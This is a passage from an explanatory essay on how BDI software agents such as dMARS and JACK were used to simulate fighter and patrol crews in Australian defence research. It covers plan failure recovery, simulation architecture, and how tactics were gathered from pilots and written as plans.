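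In this way, a failure can move up the goal-plan tree from a jammed camera to the original order. If the top goal has no untried plan either, the whole intention fails.

JACK differs mainly in its first response to a failure. Its plan bodies are sequences of statements instead of trees, so a failed statement normally ends the plan at once, unless the programmer has coded an alternative. The agent then tries its other plans if the event represents a goal, but if it is a normal event, the task fails with the plan. Settings on the event control details such as whether the agent recomputes the applicable plans after a failure and whether it leaves out those that have failed. If an order to a simulated pilot were declared as a normal event instead of a goal, the pilot would give up after one failed plan, even if its library held others.

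This procedure resembles backtracking in a logic programming language such as Prolog, except that a BDI agent does not reopen a sub-goal that has succeeded. If Prolog fails at the second of two sub-goals, it can go back and solve the first one differently. If the patrol aircraft flew directly to the vessel and cannot read its name, the agent will not go back and approach from astern, although that might have given a better view. This makes sense because an aircraft cannot undo a flight, but the agent also never considers flying the approach again.

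### Maintenance conditions and clean-up

The recovery described so far starts only when a step fails, which can take a while. An agent tests a plan's context condition once, when it considers adopting the plan. If the condition later becomes false, the agent continues with the plan.

A *maintenance condition* must stay true while the agent carries out a plan or sub-goal. In dMARS it belongs to the whole plan, and if it becomes false, the plan fails even if no step has failed. In JACK the `@maintain` statement ties a condition to one sub-goal, and the agent abandons the sub-goal if the condition stops holding. Both let an author treat a change in the world as a failure, which the recovery rules then handle.

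A plan often needs both a start condition and a maintenance condition on the same fact, but the two tests should rarely be identical. For example, the fly-past plan needs 110 minutes of fuel at the start, but requiring 110 minutes throughout would make the plan fail as soon as the aircraft had burned its first few minutes of fuel. The maintenance condition must instead require enough fuel for the rest of the plan, an amount that falls as the flight goes on.

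A plan that stops halfway can leave behind outdated beliefs and unfinished physical actions. The failure list in dMARS changes only beliefs. It can remove "passing vessel 7", recorded when the plan started, so that other plans don't go on testing against it, but it cannot close a camera hatch or make an aircraft climb. JACK's `fail()` method can contain code, so a programmer can order such actions there. The programmer still has to think of every point at which the plan might stop, because the right cleanup at the start of a low pass differs from the right cleanup in the middle of one.

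### The vessel again, in cloud

Suppose the patrol aircraft in the earlier example sets out with 120 minutes of fuel instead of 105. All three plans for identifying the vessel are now applicable, and the agent chooses to fly past because that plan comes first in the file. As before, the vessel is 25 minutes' flight away and will reach harbour in 60 minutes. A second aircraft, with a human crew and an imaging radar, is 20 minutes from the vessel. The designer has declared the order as a goal, so the agent will try other plans if one fails.

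The aircraft arrives after 25 minutes and begins its pass down the left side. At minute 29 cloud closes in and visibility falls to 2 km. The agent's response depends on whether the fly-past plan has a maintenance condition of at least 5 km of visibility. Each attempt to read the name takes five minutes, and the plans for reading it do not test visibility because their parent plan has already done so.

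| Minute | With the maintenance condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Fly-past fails; imaging needs 30 km of visibility; the agent chooses to hand over | The agent continues the pass |
| 30 | The second crew agrees to take over | The left side fails; it tries the right |
| 35 | | The right side fails; it tries a photograph |
| 40 | | The photograph fails, and so does the fly-past |
| 41 | | The second crew agrees to take over |
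| 50 | The second aircraft arrives | |
| 60 | The vessel reaches harbour | The vessel reaches harbour |
| 61 | | The second aircraft arrives |

Both agents recover and find the same answer, but the one without the condition first tries every plan for a sub-goal that the cloud has made impossible, so the second aircraft arrives a minute late.

The agent that has the condition must still pass on the vessel's track as part of its hand-over plan. It chooses to do so by data link, which means circling near the vessel and following it on radar until the other aircraft arrives at minute 50. At minute 45 the agent's aircraft has 75 minutes of fuel, exactly enough for the 45-minute flight home and the 30-minute reserve. If it stays for the remaining five minutes, it will land with 25 minutes of fuel.

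The recovery rules do nothing because nothing has failed. The hand-over plan has no fuel condition because its author expected a short radio call, not 20 minutes of circling. Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies do not help much either. A blindly committed agent stays, and so does a single-minded one, since the vessel can still be identified. An open-minded agent also stays unless something makes it give up the goal. Identifying the vessel now conflicts with landing with a fuel reserve, but the agent does not have keeping that reserve as a goal. Pollack's richer Tileworld gave agents a goal of maintaining their fuel for much the same reason.

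An author could put a maintenance condition on the hand-over plan, so that it fails when the aircraft has only enough fuel left to get home. The plan would then fail at minute 45 and the agent would look for another. It would find none, because the fly-past has already failed and imaging needs clear air, so the goal would fail too. The agent would be left with 75 minutes of fuel, no intentions and no instruction to fly home.

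The same condition works better lower in the tree, on the data-link plan. When that plan fails, the agent tries the next plan for passing on the track. It radios the vessel's last position, course and speed to the other crew by voice, and the hand-over succeeds. The aircraft still needs a separate plan to take it home, triggered by the belief that fuel is down to the margin. That plan starts a new intention, and if the agent is still circling, two intentions will try to steer the aircraft. The plan's author has to specify that the flight home suspends or replaces whatever else is running.

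A human crew would probably have seen the problem at minute 30, when it learned that relief was 20 minutes away but had only enough fuel to wait 15. The agent had both numbers, but nothing prompted it to compare them.

### Repeating and alternating

Course notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) list persistence as a feature of intentions, meaning that an agent tends to try again after a failed attempt. In software, this can lead to repeated failures. For example, if visibility around the vessel wavers between 4.8 and 5.2 km, the fly-past plan fails at 4.8 km, becomes applicable again at 5.2 km, and fails again a moment later. An agent that does not exclude failed plans could keep starting passes for hours.

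Excluding failed plans, as the dMARS rules do, prevents this loop but can also rule out a plan that would work later. If the cloud cleared for good at minute 35, the fly-past would be the best plan again, but the agent could no longer choose it for this goal. The exclusion also ends with the event it belongs to. If the commander repeats the order, the agent treats it as a new event with no recorded failures and may try the same failed fly-past again.

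Loops can also run through several plans or several agents, even when each plan is sensible on its own, and no single record of failures will show them. Suppose the second aircraft in the example had no human crew and used the same plan library. If asked to identify the vessel in cloud, it would have only one applicable plan, to hand over to another aircraft nearby, so it would hand the vessel back. In air combat, one plan might turn a simulated fighter away when its sensors report an enemy radar, and another might turn it back towards the enemy when the report lapses. If turning away makes the report lapse, the fighter will keep turning back and forth until something else happens.

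Designers can keep an agent from repeatedly starting and abandoning a plan, for example by requiring 8 km of visibility to begin a pass and abandoning it only below 5 km, or by limiting the number of attempts. But a programmer has to foresee the loop to apply these remedies. Such loops tend to appear when two people write plans at different times, which the modular design of a plan library makes easy.

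### Why seconds matter in air combat

Little has been published on how often a simulated fighter pilot should reassess its plan. The accounts of DSTO's air combat agents focus on how the agents represented tactics, and the controlled experiments on commitment to plans used simulated grids with tiles and holes.

How often an agent reassesses its plan matters because aircraft and missiles close quickly. Two fighters, each flying towards the other at 300 metres a second, close the distance by 600 metres every second. If they first detect each other at 60 km, they meet in 100 seconds. If a pilot agent reassesses every ten seconds, the range shrinks by 6 km between reassessments. A missile closing at a kilometre a second from 20 km away would give that agent two chances to react.

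The nearest published figure comes from the simulated British tank commanders that Baxter and Hepplewhite described in 1997, which received updates from the simulation at regular steps, typically of two seconds. A tank moving at ten metres a second covers 20 metres in that time, while the two fighters would close by 1.2 km. The agents used production rules and had no BDI plan library, but their designers had to make the same trade-off between thinking and acting. An agent could not predict how much computing time it would get in a step, since that depended on how many other agents were busy. Its route planner therefore always kept the best route found so far ready for use and improved it when time allowed. The designers used a specific event to trigger reconsideration. A troop commander, in charge of three to five tanks, might replan its route if one of them spotted an enemy that it had not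 known about.

Those agents had to keep pace with real time because people controlled other units in the same simulation. In a constructive simulation, the clock can wait while the agents compute, so a simulated pilot can reassess its plan every simulated second without losing any simulated time. This matches the Tileworld trials in which planning took no time, where even a cautious agent did well in a fast-changing world. But a pilot that reconsiders everything instantly reacts faster than any person could, and an analyst using it to compare two radars might attribute the pilot's speed to the radar. To make the pilot believable, the modeller has to add a reaction delay explicitly.

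## How the agents were built into Australian air combat simulations

To compare two radars, an analyst needs a simulator that models the pilots as well as the radars, aircraft and missiles. DSTO already had such simulators in 1990, but the simulated pilots were their weakest part. DSTO worked with AAII to develop its air mission simulation, SWARMM, which combined BDI agents with separate models of the equipment.

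### What the agents did and what they left to the simulator

Andrew Lucas, Anand Rao and colleagues at AAII and DSTO set out the design in a 1992 paper. It describes a prototype that ran on PRS, which dMARS later replaced. Lucas and Goss cite the paper among those on SWARMM.

The 1992 paper divides a simulator into six parts: the physics of aircraft and weapons, the sensors, the electronic warfare environment, the tactics, the user interfaces and the visual display. The simulators of the time ran to tens of thousands of lines of code, and programmers had embedded the tactics in that code. The agents took over the tactics, while the other parts stayed in place with as few changes to the physics code as possible, so DSTO could keep the models it had already paid for.

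The agents and the flight models worked at different speeds. The 1992 paper uses "real time" to mean the pace at which people make decisions, between one second and one minute. A flight model has to update far more often than that to move an aircraft smoothly, and it can do so without representing goals.

An agent called COORDINATOR created one agent for each aircraft and one for each team of aircraft, handled their exchanges with the simulator, and could change or remove them during a run. A fight between two sides of four aircraft, each flying as two pairs, would need 15 agents: eight for the aircraft, four for the pairs, two for the sides, and COORDINATOR. The team agents held the tactics, such as a pincer attack, and sent orders to the aircraft agents.

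### From radar tracks to a tactical picture

Each aircraft agent had beliefs about its own heading and position, and about the range and bearing of other aircraft. Its beliefs also depended on its role, so a wingman might know where its leader was. COORDINATOR could pass on some ranges and bearings and withhold others to represent a pilot who had not noticed an enemy. This method was simple, but the designer had to decide what the pilot would miss, whereas a real pilot misses things because of where the radar is pointing and what else needs attention.

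A range and a bearing are not yet a reason to do anything. When DSTO asked for proposals in 1990, it listed the stages between a radar contact and a decision:

1. detect the other aircraft;
2. classify it;
3. identify it;
4. infer what its pilot intends;
5. assess the threat;
6. generate tactical options;
7. evaluate the options and select one.

A workshop that DSTO organised in Sydney in 1991 extended the list with stages in which the pilot carries out the chosen option, monitors how well it is working, and returns to inferring the opponent's intention. The 1992 paper groups the stages into *situation awareness* (working out what is happening) and *tactics selection* (choosing what to do about it).

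Suppose an enemy aircraft is 60 km away and ten seconds later is 54 km away, so the range is closing at 600 metres a second. If the enemy's missiles can reach 30 km, it has 24 km left to close and at that rate will be able to fire in 40 seconds. A plan can use a belief such as "enemy able to fire in 40 seconds", but somebody has to write the calculation that produces it and decide that 30 km is the right missile range for this enemy.

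Identification is harder, because the evidence may fit several kinds of aircraft. AAII proposed to combine such evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that can give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, a radar signature might give a weight of 0.6 to "fighter or strike aircraft" and leave 0.4 uncommitted. The contact's speed might give 0.5 to "fighter" and leave 0.5 uncommitted. The theory multiplies each pair of weights and assigns the product to whatever both pieces of evidence allow:

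$$\begin{aligned}
m(\text{fighter}) &= 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5\\
m(\text{fighter or strike}) &= 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3\\
m(\text{uncommitted}) &= 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2
\end{aligned}$$

The pilot would then have fairly good evidence of a fighter and none against it. A BDI agent keeps its beliefs as plain facts, which cannot represent this.

AAII lacked the time and money to develop its whole proposal. It began with representing, selecting and carrying out tactics, because there were simple ways to emulate situation assessment. This was sensible, but it postponed full development of situation assessment, a skill DSTO considered critical in air combat. The prototype's agents could choose tactics well only if they received a good picture of the situation.

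### The commands that went back

The aircraft agents had plans for basic flying and shooting: changing to a heading, holding it for a given time or distance, keeping a lateral distance from another aircraft, keeping a target on a constant bearing, and firing and guiding a missile. The simulator calculated how the aircraft moved. DSTG's later software divides the work in much the same way. *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research* (Papasimeon and Benke, 2021) describes ACE0, a small research simulator in which a pilot agent can command its aircraft to fly to a point or change heading, and a model of the flight control system turns the command into roll, pitch and throttle.

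The 1992 paper gives one tactic in full, a plan called Simple Evade for choosing a flight path when an enemy threatens the aircraft. The goal of choosing the path triggers the plan, and the context condition is that the aircraft is already in an evasion mode. The body tests whether missiles are in the air. The paper shows how an analyst could refine Simple Evade into Complex Evade by adding the time left before a missile hits.

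| Own missile flying? | Enemy missile flying? | Simple Evade | Complex Evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | Turn 180 degrees away | Turn 180 degrees away |
| Yes | No | Keep a constant angle to the enemy | Keep a constant angle to the enemy |
| Yes | Yes | Turn as hard as possible, to the limit of the radar's swivel | Under 10 seconds: the same hard turn. 10 to 20 seconds: spiral, keeping radar lock. Over 20 seconds: turn 180 degrees away |

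The radar matters because it may still be guiding the pilot's own missile. A radar antenna can swivel only so far from the aircraft's nose, so a pilot who turns to that limit gets as far from a head-on course as possible without losing radar contact with the target. A pilot who turns right round loses that contact and can no longer guide the missile.

An analyst could make this change by adding branches to a diagram. The plan's body is still a small decision tree, the format DSTO wanted to escape, and the change increases its endings from three to five. The tree stays manageable because it covers only an aircraft that is already evading, while each of the old trees had to cover a whole tactic.

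The context condition of Complex Evade looks up the time to impact of only one named missile. If two missiles were in the air, the condition could hold separately for each, and the agent would have to pick one version of the plan, which would not account for the other missile. A pilot facing missiles from two directions would look for a turn that helped against both. To cover such cases, an author could write a plan for two missiles, then another for three, or pass the whole problem to a program that computes a flight path.

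### Why tactics needed a realistic aircraft

In the prototype, each aircraft was a simple moving point. Goss and Murray proposed replacing this with a more realistic model, and DSTO's developers came to believe that they could not develop complex tactics without a well-modelled environment.

The evasion plan shows why. In a level turn at constant speed, an aircraft changes heading at the rate

$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{v}$$

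where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load on the wings, measured as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. At 300 metres a second and a load of 5, the rate is about 9 degrees a second, so a turn of 180 degrees takes just under 20 seconds. Complex Evade orders that turn whenever impact is more than 20 seconds away. If impact is 21 seconds away, the aircraft finishes the turn with about a second to spare. A modelled aircraft that could change heading at once would spend all 21 seconds flying away.

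An analyst who tested the plan on the second kind of aircraft might conclude that 20 seconds, or even 15, was a safe threshold. Moving the plan to a better flight model would then change the results even though nobody had edited the tactic. Separating tactics from physics made plans easier to write and inspect, but the numbers in a plan still depended on a particular aircraft, radar and missile.

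This dependence led some of the research towards the simulated environment. In their 2008 chapter on simulating fighter pilots, Heinze and colleagues list "intelligent environments" among the subjects DSTO's programme had taken up. The Human Agent Virtual Environment, a research simulation from the same group, explicitly modelled how agents interact with their surroundings.

### BattleModel and interchangeable parts

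SWARMM modelled the pilot separately from the aircraft. BattleModel went further and made every model in the simulation independent, so analysts could replace an aircraft, a sensor or a pilot without rebuilding the rest. Pilots no longer had to be dMARS agents, so dMARS agents could fly in the same scenario against simpler opponents written directly in C++ or Java.

Lucas and Goss attribute DSTO's decision to build BattleModel to the success of SWARMM. DSTO built BattleModel to study the early warning aircraft that Australia was acquiring under Project Wedgetail. This aircraft carries a large radar and directs other aircraft. Its usefulness depends on what they do with its information, so a simulation of it has to include many of them over a large area. Tidhar, Heinze and colleagues (1999) presented the DSTO work in *Using Intelligent Agents in Military Simulation or "Using Agents Intelligently"*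 at a joint meeting of two American artificial intelligence conferences, one of them devoted to applications.

The growing size of simulations was a reason to mix agents with simpler programs. Busetta and colleagues observed that military simulation was moving from a few aircraft in a short engagement to whole theatres of war over several months. They warned that agents which performed well in small scenarios might not scale up, because their technology came from research laboratories. An airliner crossing the area on a fixed route needs no goals or plan library, so a program of a few lines can fly it.

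But if a dMARS pilot beats a simple opponent, such as one that always turns the same way, the result may show only that the pilot's plans suit that opponent. An analyst comparing two radars could also get different answers depending on which opponent the aircraft met.

Independent models also have to define their data in the same way. One model might measure bearings from true north and another from the aircraft's nose. JACK later provided a tool that generates matching Java and C++ code from a single definition of a data structure. This ensures that both programs read the same numbers, but a person still has to check that both measure the same angle. Someone also has to check the assumptions in the agents' plans. If an analyst gives an aircraft a radar with twice the range, a pilot agent whose plan begins an intercept at 60 km will still begin it at 60 km, and the study will understate the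 new radar's benefit.

DSTO's Land Operations Division also had a demonstrator that joined dMARS to CAEN, a simulation of ground combat. It was using JACK in a decision aid that helped commanders manage the collection of information about an enemy's possible courses of action. By 1999 DSTO was also considering JACK for modelling command and control in the surveillance of wide areas of sea and air. Lucas and Goss, one of whom was selling JACK, argue that BDI agents suit the work. Their main evidence is the spread of the technique, since they give no run times, numbers of agents, library sizes or costs.

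### Patrol crews, simulated and real

The AP-3C Orion was the Royal Australian Air Force's maritime patrol aircraft. Heinze and colleagues describe two patrol simulations, one with agents and one with air force crews, that let analysts advise the Australian Defence Force on surveillance and patrol at sea. Both used the same simulated environment, which the crews worked in through user interfaces.

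Agents can fly the same patrol hundreds of times, using the same written plans each time, while an analyst varies the search pattern or the weather. Human crews get tired and learn as they repeat a patrol, and a squadron can spare only a few of them, but they can do things that nobody wrote into a plan. An analyst might therefore use the agents to narrow a long list of tactics to two or three, and then have crews try those.

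Crews also provide a check on the agents. Goss and Murray note that analysts can test a radar or engine model against experimental data, but can establish confidence in a whole air combat model only by comparing it with studies involving aircrew. Since both patrol simulations used the same environment, a difference between a crew's patrol and an agent's would point to the tactics rather than the physics. The interface might also explain the difference, because a crew can make mistakes on an unfamiliar screen that it would not make in its own aircraft.

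Heinze and colleagues found it simpler, in both design and implementation, to add people to a system designed for agents than to add agents to a system designed for people. They had planned to swap agents and people, so they did not distinguish between them until they built the system. An agent needs every input as explicit data and every action as an explicit command, so the designer has to specify them all. A human crew can then use the same data and commands once these are connected to screens and controls.

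In the RAAF's tower simulator, instructors spoke for the pilots. According to Goss and Murray, software could replace the instructors only if it could recognise speech, understand it, compose an answer and speak it. DSTO tested two commercial speech recognisers with a senior controller. Controllers use a vocabulary of 237 words, excluding call signs and place names, but one recogniser's performance dropped seriously when the vocabulary exceeded twenty words.

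The other product could recognise up to 97 per cent of speech and worked on a scaled-down version of the simulator. Training it to a controller's voice took several hours, and when the researchers cut this to under 90 minutes, users became more frustrated. Goss and Murray concluded that recognition was still too poor for the full training simulator. Even with perfect recognition, a software pilot could have chosen only among prepared outcomes, because the simulator showed traffic in precomputed segments that joined only at certain points.

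Both limits came from the technology of the early 1990s. Speech recognition has since improved greatly, but it is still hard to recover explicit data from an interface made for people, and still costly to change a large simulator that the air force already uses.

### Recognising what an opponent intends

The agents were least equipped for the fourth of DSTO's stages, inferring an opponent's intention. Lucas, Rao and colleagues wrote in 1992 that a pilot must infer other pilots' beliefs, goals and intentions from how their aircraft behave, and that pilots facing a team must also infer the enemy pilots' joint intentions. People do this from very little information. Goss and Murray give the example of a person who infers an enemy pilot's intention from part of a track on a radar screen.

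Rao worked out a theory of how one agent could recognise the intentions of others, and he and Murray applied it to air combat in 1994. Gil Tidhar and Paolo Busetta wrote software in 1996 to demonstrate the concept. In 1999, Lucas and Goss reported that nobody had yet developed it into a robust, full-scale system.

They explain that recognising a plan while it is under way is harder than identifying a completed action, and that only the former is useful in practice. Suppose two enemy aircraft 60 km away begin to separate. They may be starting a pincer attack or widening their search, or one may be going home. An observing agent could compare their movements with a list of known manoeuvres and rule out those that no longer fit. If this takes 30 seconds and the range is closing at 600 metres a second, the enemy will be 18 km nearer by the time the agent has an answer.

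A list of known manoeuvres has the same limits as a plan library. The agent cannot recognise a manoeuvre that is not on the list, and may mistake it for the most similar one that is. An enemy who knows the list can also begin one manoeuvre and switch to another when the agent is likely to have identified the first.

Goss and Adrian Pearce tried a different source for the list. They applied machine vision methods to flight simulator data to learn what a pilot's manoeuvres look like. Their program announced each segment of a plan while the pilot was still flying it. Lucas and Goss say this showed that real-time recognition is feasible. The pilot in the simulator was not trying to hide anything, which made the task much easier than recognising an enemy's plans.

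### What became of the agents after ARTEMIS

DSTO's line of models continued with ARTEMIS in 2004. In 2008, Heinze and colleagues wrote about a series of deployed simulations built on the agent research since 1990 and described four that they considered successful. A later DST Group summary of its simulation tools lists ACE, a constructive simulation of air combat beyond visual range then in development, and CHOPPA, which simulates helicopter and other aircraft operations thousands of times faster than real time. At 2,000 times real time, a two-hour mission takes less than four seconds, so analysts can run it many times.

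In 2021 Papasimeon and Benke, both of DSTG, wrote that developers typically code simulated pilots by hand as finite state machines, behaviour trees or, at the more sophisticated end, BDI agents. A *finite state machine* has a fixed set of modes, such as "search" and "evade", and rules for switching between them. A *behaviour tree* arranges tests and actions in a hierarchy that the program works through repeatedly. ACE0 comes with example pilots of both these kinds, and with some goal-based agents that issue low-level commands. Papasimeon and Benke's description is good evidence that DSTG's researchers still regarded BDI as a current technique, but not that DSTG's studies still used any dMARS or JACK pilots.

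One reason to prefer a simpler simulator is that it is easier to start using. Papasimeon and Benke write that production simulators are hard to learn and typically require a two-week course, with one week for analysts and another for software developers. The simulators may also need a cluster of powerful computers, and their secrecy and ownership make it difficult to work with universities. By contrast, most newcomers to ACE0 finished its tutorials in one or two days and had built simple agents by the end. More than 25 researchers from six institutions had used it. ACE0 is easier to use partly because its models are less detailed and its support for teams is basic.

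Papasimeon and Benke also note that all three kinds of handwritten agent are limited by the expert knowledge that developers program into them, which reflects current practice with existing technology. This suited a study of how Orion crews should patrol, because analysts could ask experienced Orion crews. An air force considering an autonomous aircraft has no such crews to ask, and is unlikely to operate it the way it operates its present aircraft.

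## How tactics were gathered from pilots and written as plans

For aircraft that Australia already flew, DSTO could ask the crews how they fought. Heinze, Smith and Cross (1998), in *Thinking quickly*, describe acquiring this knowledge as one of the largest hurdles in simulating air defence. It came mainly from pilots and other operational staff, who had limited time and little experience of designing software.

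An analyst could save some of the pilots' time by reading first. Heinze, Smith and Cross cite the RAAF's *Air Power Manual* and Robert Shaw's *Fighter Combat*, an American textbook on manoeuvres and tactics. Kleiner (1996), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on an American programme that built software commanders for simulations. Kleiner found that the services' doctrine publications described in general terms what a commander must do, but not how commanders think when they make decisions, so analysts still needed interviews.

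### One tactic, from interview to plan

Developers seldom publish the steps between an interview and a working plan. Norling (2008), in *What Should the Agent Know?*, complained that reports on military agents, including those in SWARMM, gave little or no information about how the models were built. The interview below is therefore invented, but the manoeuvre is real. In a *stern conversion*, a fighter passes to one side of an approaching aircraft and then turns to end up behind it.

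| What the pilot says | What the analyst asks | What the analyst writes down |
|---|---|---|
| "I go and have a look at him" | What starts this? | Trigger: the goal of identifying an aircraft |
| "if he's coming towards me" | How directly? | Context condition: the two courses are nearly opposite |
| "I keep him well off to one side" | How far? | Step 1: fly to an offset of 7.4 km |
| "and turn in at about 12 km" | How hard? | Step 2: at a range of 12 km, turn 180 degrees at a load of 2 |
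| "and I come out behind him" | How far behind? | Expected result: 2 km behind |

The analyst can check these numbers with the turn formula given earlier. If both aircraft fly at 250 metres a second, a turn of 180 degrees at a load of 2 takes 46 seconds and carries the fighter 7.4 km sideways, which matches the offset. Meanwhile the other aircraft flies 11.6 km. To finish 2 km behind it, the fighter must start turning when the other aircraft still has 9.6 km to fly before drawing level. The straight-line range at that moment is

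$$\sqrt{9.6^2 + 7.4^2} \approx 12\ \text{km}$$

The pilot's figure is right, so the analyst gives the specification to a programmer, who writes the plan. The pilot then reads the plan and agrees that it matches the interview.

The plan still fails against a slower aircraft. At 200 metres a second, the other aircraft covers 2.3 km less during the turn, so the fighter comes out 300 metres in front of it instead of 2 km behind. The pilot would have seen that the aircraft was slow and turned later, at about 10 km, but did not mention this because it was habit. The analyst did not ask about it because the arithmetic had worked. Gorton and colleagues show a stern conversion as a behaviour tree in which the fighter steers through a series of sub-goals while matching the other aircraft's speed and altitude, neither of which the pilot in the example mentioned.

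### What crews could check by reading a plan

A programmer can draw the body of a dMARS plan as a diagram, so a pilot who cannot read C++ can still follow it and point out mistakes.

Heinze, Smith and Cross describe the active part that operational staff could take in designing and changing the simulations as one of the main benefits of agents. They report that this greatly shortened the time needed to prototype, test and commission the software, and that the RAAF had confidence in the resulting simulations.

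This is plausible, but it is the builders' own assessment, and "dramatically" does not specify an amount. The RAAF's confidence is evidence that crews recognised their tactics in the plans, but weaker evidence that the agents would behave like crews in situations nobody had reviewed.

Checking a model by reading its plans is called *validation by inspection*. It works well for errors visible in a single plan, such as a fighter that turns the wrong way or fires before it has identified its target. But each diagram shows only one plan, so a reader cannot easily see which plan the agent will choose when two apply, or notice that a plan is missing. In the stern conversion example, the pilot approved the 12 km figure because the pilot had supplied it. Running the plan against aircraft of different speeds would have exposed the mistake in minutes. Crews therefore need to watch the agents fly as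 well as read their plans.

### Asking experts how they decide

Experts asked to list the steps of a task usually leave out how they judge which step comes next. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods that focus on this judgement. Norling adapted two of them for BDI agents. She chose players of Quake 2, a shooting game in which players hunt each other through a maze of rooms, because the game was a rich simulated world and expert players were easy to find. Agent Oriented Software, the company that sold JACK, provided part of her funding.

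She began by watching three volunteers play a tournament against each other, and found that one lacked the expertise she would need later. In the first interviews she asked whether the players saw distinct phases in a game and what their goals were in each. She drew each player's answers as a diagram and showed it to them for approval. The diagrams for the two players she then modelled differed only slightly, in their timings.

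In later interviews, Norling asked what distinguishes experts from novices in each phase, and what the player would do in a hypothetical situation, such as hearing a fight nearby without seeing it. She also asked about incidents that were unusual or that the player had handled particularly well. The questions about incidents come from the *critical decision method*, in which the interviewer goes over a real incident several times, looking for the cues and alternatives behind each choice.

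In one interview a player explained that the sound of a lift means someone may be riding in it, so it is worth throwing grenades into the shaft. The player added that you can exploit this habit by starting the lift, running round by another route, and shooting whoever is throwing the grenades. Norling took two plans from this exchange, one to attack players in lifts and one to ambush the attackers. She also learned that the agent needed beliefs linking sounds to the positions of lifts. Her analysis raised more questions, including how the player knew that anyone would be at the top of the lift. The player had not given a context condition for the ambush plan.

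Norling thinks the method suits BDI agents because people naturally explain their actions in terms of beliefs and goals. Her short paper explains how she built the two models and shows that interviews can supply material for a plan library. It does not compare the models' play with that of the people they represented, so it leaves open how faithful they were.

### Recognition and the plan library

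The critical decision method came out of research into how experts decide under time pressure. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes a *recognition-primed decision*, in which the expert recognises a situation as typical, recognises a typical response to it, and evaluates that response by imagining how it would unfold. The expert does not list options and compare them. Klein and MacGregor (1988) had earlier written a report for the US Army on drawing out such decisions, *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*.

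Project Nemo, an American study of submarine commanders, found that they had built up a repertoire of situations and the tactics that worked in them, and drew on it instead of searching through many possibilities. Evertsz, Thangarajah and colleagues cite the study in *Agent Oriented Modelling of Tactical Decision Making* (2015) and argue that the BDI model represents this well, because a BDI agent also matches its situation to a ready-made procedure.

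BDI plan selection most closely resembles the first two parts of Klein's description. The trigger and context condition correspond to recognising the situation, and the plan corresponds to the typical response. But a context condition is either true or false, whereas an expert can see a situation as roughly typical but odd in some respect, and become wary. The basic BDI cycle also has no step for imagining how the response would unfold, which is how a human crew might have foreseen the fuel shortage in the patrol example.

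Norling had also worked on bringing recognition-primed decisions into the BDI architecture, with preliminary experiments. A designer can approximate the way a person imagines how an option would play out by writing a plan that runs a short simulation of each candidate before choosing, but this takes computing time and someone has to program the simulation. In the stern conversion example, the simulation would have caught the error if it had included the other aircraft's speed.

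### The Tactics Development Framework

Analysts also need to find and understand plans that their colleagues wrote years earlier. Evertsz and colleagues, most of them at RMIT University in Melbourne, worked with undersea warfare analysts who had more than 15 years' experience with agent-based simulation. These analysts designed submarine tactics on paper and in UML, a general notation for designing software, and then programmed them in JACK. This method became unworkable as the code grew. Some analysts wrote a model from scratch instead of trying to understand a colleague's, so any insight a submariner had contributed to the old model could be lost.

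The Tactics Development Framework (TDF) is a design method with a drawing tool. It extends Prometheus, an established method for designing BDI agents. The analyst first describes the mission's objective, constraints, risks and opportunities, along with several storylines, which are alternative ways the mission could play out. The analyst derives goals from the storylines and draws them as a hierarchy, then draws a plan diagram for each way of achieving a goal. The tool can turn the design into skeleton JACK code.

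The worked military case is a submarine under attack. Because real submarine tactics are secret, Evertsz and colleagues adapted a scenario from the computer game *Dangerous Waters*. Their goal structure for an incoming torpedo looks like this when written as text:

```
Handle incoming torpedo
    (suspend if the torpedo goes off course; resume if it returns)
    EITHER  evade the torpedo   (only if no countermeasures remain)
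    OR      deploy countermeasures:
                launch a pair of jammers  AND  launch a decoy, together
            THEN evade the torpedo
```

A submariner can read this and object to it. Suppose the submarine has a decoy left but only one jammer. It still has countermeasures, so the agent skips the first branch. On the second branch it cannot launch a pair of jammers, so deploying countermeasures fails. Evasion comes after that step, so on a literal reading the submarine never tries to evade. The published design is a deliberately simple illustration, and a fuller one would presumably cover this case. But a reader has some chance of noticing the omission in half a page, and it would be much harder to find in several hundred lines of JACK.

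TDF also groups related goals and plans into a *tactic* and describes it on a form in terms that experts use. The form records the tactic's trigger and context, the type of problem it solves, any restriction that must hold throughout, the outcome, and the source material, such as a doctrine manual. An analyst combining tactics can compare their forms to find conflicts that might otherwise be hidden several levels down in the plans. For example, one tactic may require the submarine to stay submerged while another ends with it on the surface.

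Evertsz and colleagues tested whether people understood TDF designs better than equivalent UML ones. Ten postgraduate and senior computer science students, five in each group, studied a design for an uncrewed aircraft that had to find and photograph a convoy while coping with low cloud, a fuel shortage or an incoming missile. With the diagrams in front of them, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions about what the aircraft would do.

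| | TDF | UML |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 5 |
| Average correct answers | 82.4% | 66.4% |
| Average time for the questions | 13.4 minutes | 13.6 minutes |

The difference, about two and a half questions out of 15, was statistically significant (p < 0.025 on a one-tailed test). Familiarity favoured UML, since all ten students already knew it well and the TDF group had only a 15-minute introduction to the new notation. But each group had only five people, and the inventors of one of the notations ran the comparison. The participants were students, not pilots, and the questions measured whether they understood the design, not whether its tactics were sound. The result supports the claim that better diagrams help readers follow an agent's behaviour. The study did not test the older claim about dMARS, that crews who read plans produce better simulations faster.

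The undersea warfare analysts also tried TDF on their own simulations and sent written comments, but Evertsz and colleagues could not see their sensitive models. The analysts expected the framework to be very useful for studies that run a scenario thousands of times with random variations, where nobody can check the program by reading its code. Analysts need to know which situations the tactics cover before they can interpret the average result.

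The developers later applied TDF to other settings. In *Using Agent-Based Tactics Models to Control Virtual Actors in VBS3*, Evertsz, Thangarajah and Ambukovski connected it to VBS3, a military training simulation, so that TDF tactics could control the virtual characters. In *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems*, Evertsz and Thangarajah (2020) showed TDF diagrams to people playing the strategy game StarCraft alongside software characters. The players worked significantly better with the characters when the diagrams appeared at the right moments. This is further evidence that the diagrams are understandable, in this case to people who had to act on them.

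### What interviews miss and what they cost

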